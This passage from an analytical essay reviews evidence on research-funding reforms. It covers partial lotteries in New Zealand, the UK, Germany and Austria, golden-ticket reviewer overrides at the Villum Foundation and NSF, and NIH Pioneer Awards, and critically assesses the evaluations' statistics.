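A panel screened applications with a yes-or-no decision and rejected 78% of them, so most never reached the lottery. About two-thirds of those that passed won funding. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money for every application that passed, so chance did not affect who won. After the first year, only 16 applications lost a draw in six years.

The council sent a survey to 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and 126 (39%) replied. Of these, 63% said a draw was an acceptable way to allocate Explorer Grants and 25% said it wasn't. Fewer supported draws for other kinds of grant, with 40% in favor and 37% against. Several supporters said a draw was acceptable only if the applications left after the first stage were of equal merit. Ten respondents suggested funding the standout applications directly and drawing lots among the rest, which is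 the three-tier design.

Winners were more likely than declined applicants to reply and to accept the draw. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 61% of winners replied, compared with 24% of those the panel had declined. Of those who replied, 78% of winners accepted the draw, compared with 44% of the declined. Weighting the answers by the size of each group lowers support in those years from 55% to about 50%. The 2019 applicants are probably a better guide, because they answered before they knew their results. Of the 50 who replied, 37 (74%) accepted the draw.

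Most respondents (75%) said that the draw made no difference to the time they spent on their applications, and 69% said it didn't change how they approached them. Some advocates had hoped that a lottery would save applicants time, since there is less point in polishing a proposal if the final decision is random. Liu and colleagues suggest that it didn't because applicants still had to convince a panel first. At that stage, 78% of applications failed.

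A draw also creates a natural experiment, because its winners and losers should be alike on average. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). These results are compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in publications to a 39% increase. In a news item from HERC, a health economics center at Oxford, co-author Philip Clarke called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept.

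Barnett and colleagues' experiment tests the effect of receiving funding, not the effect of choosing recipients by lottery instead of by panel. Everyone in it had passed the same screen and entered a draw, and no comparison group had won grants through a panel's ranking. Even if the winners had published twice as much as the losers, this would only have shown that funding helps researchers publish.

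### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants partly by lottery since 2022. Its Fellows check applications against a quality threshold, and a draw among those that pass decides the awards. About 60% pass, compared with 22% in New Zealand, so chance plays a much larger part.

Applications rose by about 70% after the British Academy introduced partial randomisation, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The latest round drew more than 1,100 applications, up from about 600 before the change. Applicants and award holders also became more diverse.

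| Group | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British researchers | 13% to 19% | 11% to 17% |
| Black or Black British researchers | 3% to 4% | 2% to 3% |

Most of the change among winners came from the change in who applied. Before the lottery, Asian and Asian British researchers submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards, about 85% of their proportional share. Under the lottery, they submitted 19% of applications and won 17% of awards, when the earlier rate would have given them about 16%. Their odds relative to other applicants barely moved. A fair draw gives every application that passes the screen the same chance, so any remaining gap must come from the screen or from luck.

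Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, estimated that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year to the academy's small grants. They compared the change in applications to the small grants with the change in two of the academy's fellowship schemes, to avoid mistaking a general rise in applications for an effect of the lottery. Applicant numbers rose at both Russell Group universities (a group of large research universities) and others, and rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian applicants. This is the best evidence that a lottery changes who applies, although Thomas and colleagues can't say whether the draw itself or the publicity around it attracted people.

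If the number of awards stayed the same, a 70% rise in applications would cut the success rate by about 40%. Applicants as a group would also spend more time competing for the same money, unless each application took much less time to write.

A German funder instead held the lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues report in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects from women by 23%, while the estimated cost of the whole process fell. An early lottery leaves reviewers fewer proposals to read, but it also discards some before anyone has judged them.

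Nobody yet knows whether the British Academy's lottery has led to better or worse research. The academy has extended it to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and the original three-year trial was too short to follow their results. If about 60% of 1,100 applications pass the screen, about 660 enter the draw in one round, so a comparison of winners with losers could be far more precise than the one in New Zealand.

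### The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! program

Experiment!, the Volkswagen Foundation's three-tier program, funded high-risk ideas in the life sciences, natural sciences and engineering. Grants were worth up to €120,000 over 18 months, according to the foundation. Its program directors made the first selection, according to DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment. In 2017, the first round with a draw, this step eliminated about four in five of the 594 applications, leaving 119. A jury of eight approved 17 of those directly, and 85 entered the lottery, the foundation reports. The lottery awarded about as many grants as the jury, so each application in it had roughly a one-in-five chance. It covered most of the shortlist, whereas the Swiss tie-breaker usually involves only a handful of proposals.

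The foundation hired Martina Röbbecke and Dagmar Simon to evaluate the scheme. Röbbecke and Simon (2020), in *Die Macht des Zufalls* ("The Power of Chance"), describe online surveys of all grant winners and interviews with some of them. They also compared the projects approved before and after the draw began. According to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial*, winners thought that the draw helped niche subjects, which a jury from large disciplines might not appreciate. According to the Volkswagen Foundation's summary, Röbbecke and Simon concluded that partial randomization suits programs that seek new scientific ground, and that it can make the group of winners more diverse and reduce the risk of bias.

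The surveys are weak evidence for that conclusion because they covered only people who won. In New Zealand, winners accepted the draw far more often than applicants the panel had declined. The before-and-after comparison is more useful, but it can't separate the effect of the draw from changes in who applied or who sat on the jury. Neither the surveys nor the comparison shows whether the projects chosen by lot turned out better or worse than the jury's choices.

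### Austria's 1000 Ideas program

The most detailed evidence comes from the Austrian Science Fund's (FWF) 1000 Ideas program, which offers about €175,000 for up to two years to test a radically new idea. In five calls between 2020 and 2025, it funded 107 of 1,135 applications (9%). The FWF's mainstream program, for Principal Investigator projects, funds about 23%. At the FWF's request, the consultancy Technopolis evaluated 1000 Ideas using surveys, 15 interviews and publication data. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* that the program is working as intended.

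Two members of the FWF's Scientific Board first score each proposal without knowing who wrote it. Proposals that average about 4 out of 5 go to two members of an international jury. In one recent call, 50 to 60 of about 220 proposals qualified this way. Jury members can also pick up lower-scoring proposals, and the FWF puts those on which the two Board members disagreed sharply in a separate group. The jury then meets, recommends some proposals for immediate funding and labels others "worthy of funding". The Board uses sealed letters to draw winners from those labeled "worthy of funding", choosing about as many as the jury recommended for immediate funding. Winners never learn whether the jury or the draw chose them.

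Blind review was acceptable to 97% of the winners who answered and 85% of the unsuccessful applicants. Postdoctoral researchers thought it helped them because reviewers judged the idea instead of the person. But Board members work in the same Austrian research community as the applicants and might recognize them. One reviewer tried to work out who had written two proposals and was right once. Others pointed out that hiding an applicant's record makes it harder to judge whether the project is feasible. Vingre and colleagues didn't compare blind review with a version that showed names, so they can't say how much anonymity changed the decisions.

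The draw was more controversial. It was acceptable to 81% of winners and 57% of unsuccessful applicants, and about half of each group thought it increased the risk of choosing low-quality projects. Only 60% of winners and 48% of unsuccessful applicants said they knew about the draw when they applied. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at the University of Leeds, which put six of 26 eligible applications into a draw for a single award. Participants saw modest gains in efficiency and less bias, but some worried about fairness and quality.

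**Novelty.** Applicants' own descriptions don't help much in judging whether the program selects for novelty, because 86% of winners and 84% of unsuccessful applicants strongly agreed that their ideas were novel or unconventional. Vingre and colleagues also compared how the two groups' publications changed after the funding decision. Winners' papers began to draw on a wider mix of fields, an increase of about a sixth of a standard deviation (0.027 on an index with a standard deviation of 0.156). Winners also gained more citations in policy documents, but there was no clear effect on ordinary citations, patent citations, disruption or the novelty of the papers' text.

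The program increased the diversity of fields that papers cite, but the direct measure of new ideas didn't rise, so the executive summary goes too far in presenting the result as proof that the program "causally increases the novelty of research". The increase in interdisciplinarity was slightly smaller (0.023) when the comparison was with winners in the mainstream program, and it was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. The program may have encouraged researchers to work across fields, but the evidence for a broader rise in novelty is weak.

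There is somewhat better evidence that the program funded work that would not otherwise have happened. Among winners, 56% said their project wouldn't have gone ahead without the grant, and another 30% were unsure. Winners have an interest in the program's survival, but their answers are consistent with where the ideas came from. About half the ideas already existed but had never been submitted to a funder, and nearly all the rest were new ideas prompted by the call for proposals.

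**Follow-on funding.** The FWF has spent €16.3 million on the program. Vingre and colleagues credit it with attracting €47.5 million in later grants, or about three euros for each one spent, based on data from Researchfish, an online system for reporting the results of grants. In the survey, 12 winners reported later grants totaling only €6.2 million. About 62% of the winners who received the survey answered it, so adjusting for those who didn't would bring the total to roughly €10 million, less than the program cost.

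Vingre and colleagues acknowledge the difference and suggest that the larger figure may include big collaborative grants only partly linked to the original project. The Researchfish data contain just 22 entries for further funding, which would average more than €2 million each. Even the smaller figure doesn't show how much the program added, since some winners would have raised money anyway. The evaluation doesn't report how much comparable unsuccessful applicants went on to raise, which would be a useful benchmark.

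A program that takes real risks should produce some failures. In the survey, 21% of winners reported one, such as a major approach that didn't work or a hypothesis that the data didn't support. Another 45% said the question didn't apply because their project was still running. Excluding them, about 12 of 31 respondents, or 39%, reported a failure. This figure is more informative than the one-fifth in the executive summary, although it comes from very few people.

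Some failures were still useful. One researcher couldn't answer the original question because the available method wasn't good enough, but improved the method along the way. About two-thirds of respondents to whom the question applied said their project had produced valuable insights even though its first hypothesis or approach had failed, and none disagreed. Other projects succeeded. In one on cerebral malaria, switching off one gene in mice raised survival from 0% to 100%. Hypotheses also fail in mainstream research, and without a failure rate for mainstream projects, the 39% figure doesn't show that 1000 Ideas takes more risk.

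### Does the program produce more varied results?

Vingre and colleagues' main statistical evidence for greater risk is outcome dispersion, or how widely results vary rather than how good they are on average. They measured citations relative to other papers from the same field and year. They then used a model to remove each researcher's usual citation level and each group's average trend, and compared the spread of the remaining variation in the period after the funding decision.

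| Applicants | Spread in mainstream program | Spread in 1000 Ideas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 2.454 | 3.009 | 0.555 |
| Rejected | 2.521 | 2.969 | 0.448 |

Citations varied more, as measured by their standard deviation, among applicants funded by 1000 Ideas than among those funded by the mainstream program. Vingre and colleagues attribute this to the conditions of the funding. But the difference between the two programs' rejected applicants is about 80% as large. The simplest explanation is that 1000 Ideas attracts researchers whose citations already vary more.

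Vingre and colleagues reject this explanation because the difference was statistically significant among funded applicants but not among rejected applicants (p = 0.30). A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference, particularly when the estimate is this large. They would need to test whether 0.555 is reliably larger than 0.448, and they don't report such a test.

One result does support their reading. Within 1000 Ideas, their test found a significant difference between funded and rejected applicants (p = 0.024), even though the two standard deviations, 3.009 and 2.969, are almost equal. This is possible because the test uses absolute deviations, while a standard deviation squares them and so gives extra weight to extreme values. A few very highly cited papers by rejected applicants could hide a real difference in the rest of the distribution. The evaluation doesn't give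 the average deviations, so the size of that difference is unclear.

The data also cover everything a researcher published in a given year, including work unrelated to the grant. Winners had to hold at least a half-time research position that the grant didn't pay for, so many probably had other projects under way. The figures therefore measure how much citations vary among 1000 Ideas applicants, and only indirectly how much the results of the funded projects vary.

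### Can a fair draw favor novel work?

The evaluation's most surprising claim is that the lottery makes novelty count for more and past citations for less. Vingre repeats in *Funding high-risk research* that the lottery appears to change what gets funded. The evaluation's claim rests on a model that uses the papers applicants had published before the decision to predict whether they won funding. The model estimates separate effects for applications with and without a variable called "Selected in Lottery". The table shows how many percentage points the chance of funding changes when a measure is one standard deviation higher.

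| Measure of the applicant's earlier papers | Without lottery status | With lottery status |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | −0.2 | −15.8 |
| Interdisciplinarity | −2.0 | +10.5 |
| Disruption | −0.4 | +52.6 |
| Novelty of the text | −2.0 | +3.3 |

The variable presumably marks applications that entered the draw, whether they won or lost, since the accompanying text refers to proposals "subject to" the lottery. Its name suggests that it marks applications that won, but that can't be right, because all of those would have received funding and the model would have had no losers to compare them with.

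On that reading, the right-hand column compares winners and losers of the same draws. The result of a fair draw of sealed letters doesn't depend on an applicant's earlier papers or on whether their research is interdisciplinary, so the true effects in that column should all be zero. The large numbers must come from chance or from a problem in the data.

Chance is a likely explanation because so few applications reached the draw. For disruption, the standard error implies a 95% range from about −1.5 to 107 percentage points, which includes impossible values. The evaluators' data cleaning may also have contributed. If an applicant had ever won a 1000 Ideas grant, the evaluators kept only that person's first winning application. This seems to remove from the losing group some people who lost one draw and won in a later call, so the remaining losers may no longer be comparable with the winners.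 Vingre and colleagues warn that the small numbers make these results only indicative, but they give the results more weight than that in their conclusions.

A draw can still matter by keeping reviewers' preferences, which affect the initial screening, from also affecting the choice among proposals that pass. In the left-hand column, applicants with more interdisciplinary records were slightly less likely to win. If the jury would have applied the same penalty when choosing among the "worthy" proposals, a draw would remove it at that stage, but it couldn't give these applicants an advantage.

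To measure this effect, the FWF could ask the jury to rank the whole "worthy" group before each draw. The ranking would show which proposals the jury would have funded without a lottery, which is otherwise unknown. Researchers could then compare the novelty of those proposals with that of the average proposal in the draw. If the jury's choices were consistently less novel, the lottery would be correcting a bias against novelty at that stage.

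The survey gives little reason to expect a large effect. Among applicants the jury funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure. The figure was 46% among those who entered the draw and 40% among those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the gap between them could easily be chance. But if a cautious jury were leaving the riskiest ideas to the lottery, one would expect the gap to run the other way.

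In its response to the evaluation, the FWF says it will keep 1000 Ideas as a separate program, budget permitting, and explain the draw more clearly. It will decide how to use randomization based on the level of competition and the quality of applications, using criteria set in advance.

### Why a proper trial would be so large

A direct test would randomly assign proposals that have passed the same screen to either a lottery or a panel, then compare the projects that each method funded. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works out what this would require, using a large British health research program as an example.

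The number of projects depends mainly on the size of the difference that the trial needs to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of funded projects needed under each method is approximately

21 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

Stafford and colleagues assume that the lottery raises the benefit to patients by 0.4 standard deviations, which they call a moderate effect. Detecting that difference would take 132 funded projects under each method, or 264 in all. If one application in five wins funding, the trial needs 1,320 applications. They assume that the funder can enter 180 a year, so making the awards would take 7.3 years. (Their assumptions seem to give 240 a year, from four panels with 60 each, which would shorten this to 5.5 years.) They allow about ten more years for results to reach patients, so the final answer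 would come around year 17.

Halving the effect to 0.2 standard deviations would quadruple the number of funded projects needed, to about 1,050, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. At 180 applications a year, making that many awards would take almost 30 years. A small effect is the more realistic assumption for a draw near the funding line, where the NIH evidence suggests that a panel's ranking is almost useless. A funder that expects a lottery to do about as well as a panel, at lower cost, would need a trial large enough to rule out even a fairly small loss in performance.

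Rare breakthroughs are even harder to study. Suppose a panel chooses projects with a 5% chance of a major success and a lottery chooses projects with a 10% chance. Reliably detecting even that large a difference would take about 580 funded projects under each method. The 1000 Ideas program makes about 21 awards a year, so it would need more than 50 years. Several funders would have to run the same trial and agree on what counts as a major success.

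Some questions don't need a full trial. Stafford and colleagues suggest "shadow experiments", in which a funder makes its decisions as usual and simulates a lottery on the same proposals. A computer can repeat the draw thousands of times to show how often a lottery would have chosen more women, more small universities or more unusual topics than the panel did. This costs little and gives an answer immediately, but it can't show how unfunded projects would have turned out or how a real lottery would change who applies, which is the clearest effect found at the British Academy.

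## Giving one reviewer the power to fund a rejected proposal

A single-reviewer override, or golden ticket, lets one reviewer's opinion outweigh the panel's, whereas in a lottery, differences of opinion about the proposals in the draw don't affect which ones are funded. A Danish foundation has used golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to test them.

### The decisive vote in Denmark

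The Villum Foundation, a private funder of science and engineering, created the Villum Experiment because, according to its 2025 call, consensus panels may exclude breakthrough ideas that look unripe or naive at first. Grants are worth up to DKK 2 million (about US$300,000) over two years. In 2023 the foundation funded 49 of more than 400 applications (University of Copenhagen, *The unorthodox research ideas still have golden days*, 2023).

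The Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* and its instructions to reviewers set out these steps:

1. Applicants submit an anonymous proposal and budget. Their CVs go in a separate file.
2. Three members of an international panel, which had 21 members in 2025, read each proposal. They work alone and the Villum Foundation forbids them to coordinate.
3. Each reviewer grades the proposal's originality, potential impact and fit with the program, then gives an overall grade from "unsuitable" to "outstanding". A proposal fits if conventional programs would be unlikely to suit it.
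4. Each reviewer may cast one decisive vote in the whole round, for a proposal that seems truly extraordinary, and must give reasons in writing.
5. The foundation ranks the proposals by score, taking the votes into account. It then checks the CVs of the top applicants and can disqualify those without the right expertise, although the Villum Foundation reports that everyone passed this check in earlier rounds.
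6. The foundation's board makes the awards.

The vote does not quite guarantee funding. On its review form, the Villum Foundation promises only that it "strives to grant" proposals that receive one, and it says elsewhere that the board needs strong arguments to reject them.

If 21 reviewers had shared 400 proposals in 2023, each would have read about 57 and could have voted for only one. Their votes could have decided at most 21 of the 49 awards, and probably fewer, because reviewers don't know their colleagues' scores and some will vote for a proposal that would have won anyway.

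The Villum Experiment also differs from ordinary review in having anonymous applicants, highly standardized applications and no deliberation among reviewers (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*). If the program funded unusually good or risky work, it would be hard to tell how much of that came from the vote.

### What NSF proposes

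In 2023 NSF agreed with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to design experiments in research funding. According to rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, NSF has since started a golden-ticket trial, but is running it privately and may not publish the results. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) also states that NSF's technology directorate has begun piloting golden tickets, though its source is a 2023 news story.

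The newer plan would cover the whole agency. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for money for a metascience unit, which would study how NSF funds science, and lists a trial of golden tickets among the unit's first tasks. The request's overview describes the trial in half a sentence and doesn't specify how many tickets a reviewer would get, whether reviewers would use them before or after seeing the panel's scores, or what NSF would compare the results with.

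*NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a memo from the agency's acting director, confirmed in September that NSF will experiment with the tickets. Stone hopes they will help NSF find ideas too divisive for a committee and attract better reviewers, who may like having more say. He adds that every funded proposal must still meet a standard of scientific rigor. If the panel applies that standard, it could reject the champion's choice as insufficiently rigorous, which would leave the ticket little power to override the panel.

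Some researchers doubt that NSF's main aim is to improve its grantmaking. *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026) reports worries about political interference and quotes Mary Feeney, a former NSF program director, who wants the metascience office to be independent and trusted. On its NSF page, *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)*, the new office promises to share its experiments and findings publicly, which would improve on the private pilot.

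### What the champion has to know

A champion is a reviewer who rates a proposal very highly when others do not. Golden tickets make sense only if the champion's enthusiasm contains information that the panel's average rating does not. They aren't justified just because reviewers disagree or because panels sometimes reject work that later succeeds.

Suppose three reviewers score proposals out of ten. A contested proposal gets 9, 4 and 2, for an average of 5. A runner-up just below the funding line gets 6, 6 and 6. Let the gap be the distance between the highest score and the second highest, which is 5 for the contested proposal and 0 for the runner-up. A simple model of a proposal's worth is

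expected value = a × average + b × gap

The premise is that b is greater than zero. But a funder with money for one more award has to choose between the contested proposal, worth 5a + 5b, and the runner-up, worth 6a. The ticket is the better choice only if b is more than one-fifth of a. If b is positive but smaller than that, the champion knows something real about the proposal, but the funder would still do better to fund the runner-up.

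The case against golden tickets is that b may be zero. If every score is the proposal's true quality plus a random error, and all the errors follow the same bell curve, then the average contains all the information about quality that the scores can provide. In that case, the 9 is only a large error in the proposal's favor. Reviewers agreed so little in the NIH experiments that this is a serious possibility.

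The model fails if one reviewer knows more than the others. Two reviewers of laboratory B, the pain researchers whose measurement doesn't exist yet, may see only missing pilot data, while a third has built similar instruments and can tell that this one is feasible. Averaging treats the third reviewer's knowledge as noise. A ticket also ties the decision to one named person. With a panel, the White House argues, everyone can attribute a cautious decision to the scientific community, so nobody has to answer for it.

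Some evidence suggests that disagreement among reviewers is a sign of risk. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), whose work Wang cites, had 605 experienced reviewers evaluate mock review statements, and scores varied more for the riskier statements. But Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), also cited by Wang, found that reviewers at 49 journals disagreed about equally at all levels of novelty, which fits the result of the medical school experiment.

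Enough rejected proposals have a champion for the rule to matter. In Swiss voting data that Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary. Random error alone would produce many such cases, so the figure doesn't show how many of these reviewers were right.

A ticket also can't help a proposal that nobody on the panel likes. If one expert in ten would champion laboratory B's idea, a panel of three reviewers has a 27% chance of including at least one such expert, and a panel of ten has a 65% chance. Even then, the champion must like the idea more than every other proposal, because they have only one ticket.

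### Evidence from grants

The published study of the Villum vote, *Risk-taking and research funding* (Bloch, Utoft and colleagues, 2026), is about how researchers experience the program. According to Wang, it used interviews and surveys to examine how grantees perceive risk. In related work at Aarhus University, researchers interviewed 24 grantees about whether the grant's conditions allow them to take risks. The Villum Foundation paid for *A study of the influence of blind peer review*, the university's wider project on the program.

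Grantees can judge well whether a grant gave them room to try something uncertain, but not whether the decisive votes led to better projects being funded than the panel's scores would have, since that requires a comparison with the unfunded proposals. Their descriptions of their own work are also weak evidence, as in Austria's 1000 Ideas program.

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) compared reviewers' scores with later citations. According to Wang, it covered 227 funded applications out of 2,063 submitted and found no link between citations and either the standard deviation or the range of the scores. This result counts less against golden tickets than it may seem to, because proposals with one enthusiast and several skeptics mostly fall below the funding line and so would be missing from a sample of funded grants,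 as Barnett, Glisson and Gallo note. A wide range of scores can also come from a single critic just as easily as from a single champion.

### Wang's test on rejected papers

Wang avoided both problems by using 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a conference that publishes individual reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted papers. The sample excludes 2020 because that year's scale had only four values. Wang asked which of these papers a selection rule would have accepted if the conference had had a few more places, and how often other researchers later cited them.

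The outcome was each paper's citation percentile among submissions from the same year, counting citations over two years. The number of extra places ranged from 1% to 10% of the papers accepted that year. Wang compared a lottery among all the rejected papers with four ways of ranking them:

- **Panel average** ranks papers by their mean score, which amounts to moving the acceptance line down.
- **Highest score** ranks them by their single most favorable review.
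- **Score variance** puts the papers with the most disagreement first, whether the outlying review is good or bad.
- **Minority support** uses the gap between the two highest scores, after a statistical adjustment that removes its linear relationship with the average and the number of reviewers. This is Wang's stand-in for a golden ticket.

The results with 10% more places were:

| Rule | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
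|---|---|---|
| Panel average | 6.63 points higher | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | 5.61 points higher | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Score variance | 1.91 points higher | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Minority support | 1.12 points lower | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The panel average therefore beat minority support by 7.75 points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Most of that difference comes from the panel average doing better than a lottery. Minority support did 1.12 points worse than a lottery, which could easily be chance.

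Wang counted two rules as practically equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay within five points of zero. Minority support and the lottery met this test with 10% more places (−3.30 to 0.63) but not with 5% more (−5.47 to 0.54). Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, so the equivalence claim deserves slightly less weight than the finding that minority support showed no advantage.

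In a second test, which comes closer to the premise, Wang paired rejected papers with the same average score, number of reviewers and year, where only one paper in each pair had a score at or above the estimated acceptance threshold. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the one with the supportive reviewer did 0.17 points better (−2.60 to 2.76), which is essentially no difference. The supporters weren't necessarily passionate, though, since about 62% of all the rejected papers had at least one score that high.

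The good result for highest score may not be evidence in favor of champions, because papers with one very high score tend to have high averages too. After Wang adjusted for the average, the advantage disappeared (−1.29 points, −3.42 to 1.23). The result still matters to a funder because if reviewers used their tickets on the papers they scored highest, the choices might be only about one point worse than the runners-up. The loss of nearly eight points applies to a rule that looks for the reviewer who disagrees most with the others.

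Score variance also beat minority support by 3.02 points (0.51 to 5.98). This may be because ignoring a lone critic succeeds more often than following a lone champion, but Wang didn't test this, and the variance rule's results varied from year to year. Xie and colleagues (2024), whom Wang cites, had already found that reviewer disagreement at the same conference was associated with more citations, even among rejected papers.

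### How far the result carries over to grants

Wang's results count against the premise as a general claim, but they are weaker evidence about real golden tickets because conference papers report finished work. Reviewers can inspect the results, so a champion is less likely to know something that isn't in the paper. Laboratory B's champion would be judging whether an unbuilt instrument could work, and special knowledge should matter most in that kind of judgment.

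The outcome measure also favors safe work. Citations within two years are an easy sign of success, and percentiles stop at 100, so a paper that transforms its field scores barely higher than one that does very well. Suppose a risky project has a 5% chance of reaching the 100th percentile and otherwise reaches the 40th. Its average is 43, below that of a safe project that always reaches the 50th, even if the rare success would be worth 40 safe projects. Wang acknowledges that a rule that doesn't change the average could still find more of the extreme successes.

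Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. Under three assumptions about these papers, minority support stayed between 0.69 and 1.52 points below the lottery, and panel average stayed at least 5 points above it. But if champions were especially likely to be right about the papers with no record, there would be no way to tell from the data.

Perhaps the most important difference is that an ICLR reviewer can give a high score to any number of papers, while a Villum reviewer picks one proposal out of 57 and defends the choice in writing. A lone 8 at ICLR may come from someone who gives every paper an 8, and Wang couldn't correct for this because the conference gives reviewers a new alias for every paper. The Villum reviewer has probably thought harder about the choice, so it may contain information that a score doesn't. The closest evidence on deliberate choices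 comes from ARPA-E, whose program directors favor proposals that divide reviewers.

The Villum Foundation could test its votes by comparing the proposals that won only because of a decisive vote with the runners-up that would otherwise have received the money. Those runners-up have no grant, so a fair comparison would require the foundation to fund some of them too, preferably by choosing at random between the two groups. With at most 21 decisive votes a year, the foundation would need more than six years to reach the 132 projects per group that a lottery trial would need, and longer to see their results.

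## Long, flexible awards to individual scientists

Lotteries and golden tickets change how a funder chooses among proposed projects. A funder can also choose a scientist, commit money for five years or more, and leave most of the research plan open. Researchers have studied two American schemes of this kind in some depth: the NIH Director's Pioneer Award and the investigator program of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private nonprofit that funds biomedical research.

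### How a Pioneer Award differs from an R01

The NIH started the Pioneer Award in 2004, amid concerns that its ordinary peer review had become too conservative. The NIH (2026) gives the current terms in its announcement for fiscal 2027.

| | R01 | Pioneer Award |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | A defined project | One investigator and a broad idea |
| Preliminary data | Usually expected | Not required |
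| Research plan | Specific aims and methods | An essay, with no detailed plan |
| Direction | May continue current work | Must depart substantially from current work |
| Direct costs | Depend on the project | $700,000 a year for five years |
| Renewal | Possible | Not possible |

Direct costs are the costs of the research itself, excluding university overhead. Applicants submit no itemized budget, and recipients can change direction as they learn more. In return, they must spend at least 51% of their research effort on the award for the first three years. The minimum falls to 33% in the fourth year and 25% in the fifth to give them time to find other support. A scientist who already runs several large projects would have to cut back on them.

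Laboratory B, the pain researchers with no pilot results, could apply for this award. But they would be ineligible if they had already worked on the question for years, because a Pioneer project can't be an obvious extension of current research. The award suits scientists who are about to change direction, so it is a poor fit for someone ten years into a slow problem.

One specially convened group reviews all the applications, whatever their field. It concentrates on the importance and novelty of the idea, the applicant's record of innovation, and whether the work is a new direction. Three referees write confidential letters about each applicant's creativity. The group generally discusses only the top half of the applications, and a panel of outside experts then interviews the strongest candidates. An NIH advisory council reviews the recommended applications, and the NIH then makes the awards,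 taking into account its priorities, such as the balance of fields among the winners.

Reviewers could still judge these applications as they would ordinary ones. The announcement keeps the standard NIH questions, including whether the methods suit the project's specific aims, although applicants may not submit any. The NIH also recommends that applicants state prominently that they are leaving out a detailed plan and extensive preliminary data.

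For fiscal 2027 the NIH intends to spend about $8 million on about seven awards. Direct costs alone for seven five-year awards would total $24.5 million, so the $8 million presumably covers the first year, including overhead. Applications closed on September 9, 2026, and interviews will take place in March and April 2027. The NIH program page listed no open call in late October. The program is smaller than it was in 2005 and 2006, when the NIH made 13 awards each year.

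### Five comparisons for the first 35 awards

The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, evaluated the 35 Pioneer Awards made from 2004 to 2006, when the award paid $500,000 a year. Its report, *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012), followed the recipients' publications through 2011 and compared them with those of five other groups.

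| Comparison group | What is roughly equal | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| 35 matched R01 grants | Topic and the investigator's record | Award size |
| The holders of those 35 grants, counting all their papers | Topic and the investigator's record | Total funding, which is unknown |
| 30 random portfolios of R01 grants | Total cost | Investigators and topics |
| 39 HHMI investigators appointed in 2005 | Flexibility and support for risky work | Funding, career stage and topics |
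| 30 Pioneer finalists who did not win | The investigator's record | Topics and later funding, which is unknown |

Lal and colleagues drew the matched group from the 12,007 new R01 grants awarded in the same years. They used software that sorts grants by their wording to find 730 on topics similar to the Pioneers'. From these, they chose one R01 for each Pioneer Award, looking for holders who resembled the Pioneers in years since their degree, early-career awards, past NIH funding and the rank of their institution. They couldn't also match on grant size because only 2% of the R01s were as large as a Pioneer Award, and about 85% of those near that size paid for clinical research, while the Pioneers did more basic research.

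The Pioneer Awards led to 518 papers and the matched R01s to 295, but the two groups did not differ significantly in papers or citations per dollar of direct costs. Citations per paper were also similar, except among the most cited papers. Several Pioneer papers had more than 400 citations, while no paper from the matched R01s had more than 281. This may be a sign of rare, very large successes, but with 75% more papers, the Pioneer group was also more likely to include a highly cited one by chance.

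Each random portfolio contained enough R01 grants to match the $87.5 million in direct costs of the 35 Pioneer Awards, which allows a comparison at equal cost.

| | Pioneer Awards | Matched R01s | Typical random portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 35 | 35 | 86 |
| Papers | 266 | 266 | 530 |
| Total citations | 5,031 | 4,293 | 5,757 |
| Citations of the median paper | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Citations of a paper at the 90th percentile | 55 | 52 | 32 |

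For the same money, the random R01s produced about twice as many papers as the Pioneer Awards and slightly more citations in total, but the Pioneer papers had more citations each. Papers from the matched R01s did about as well as the Pioneer papers. These were ordinary project grants held by unusually accomplished scientists, and they cost less than the Pioneer Awards. Lal and colleagues conclude that neither funding nor the type of grant is likely to explain why the matched R01s did better than the random ones. The remaining explanations are the scientists and their topics, which could also explain most of the Pioneers' lead over the random R01s.

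The figures in this table come from an NIH database that ended in 2010. It lists about half as many Pioneer papers as the fuller count, but 90% as many papers from the matched R01s. The Pioneers tended to publish later in the grant period, so the comparison with random portfolios may understate their results. This doesn't affect the per-dollar comparison with the matched R01s, which used the fuller count.

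### What the experts thought

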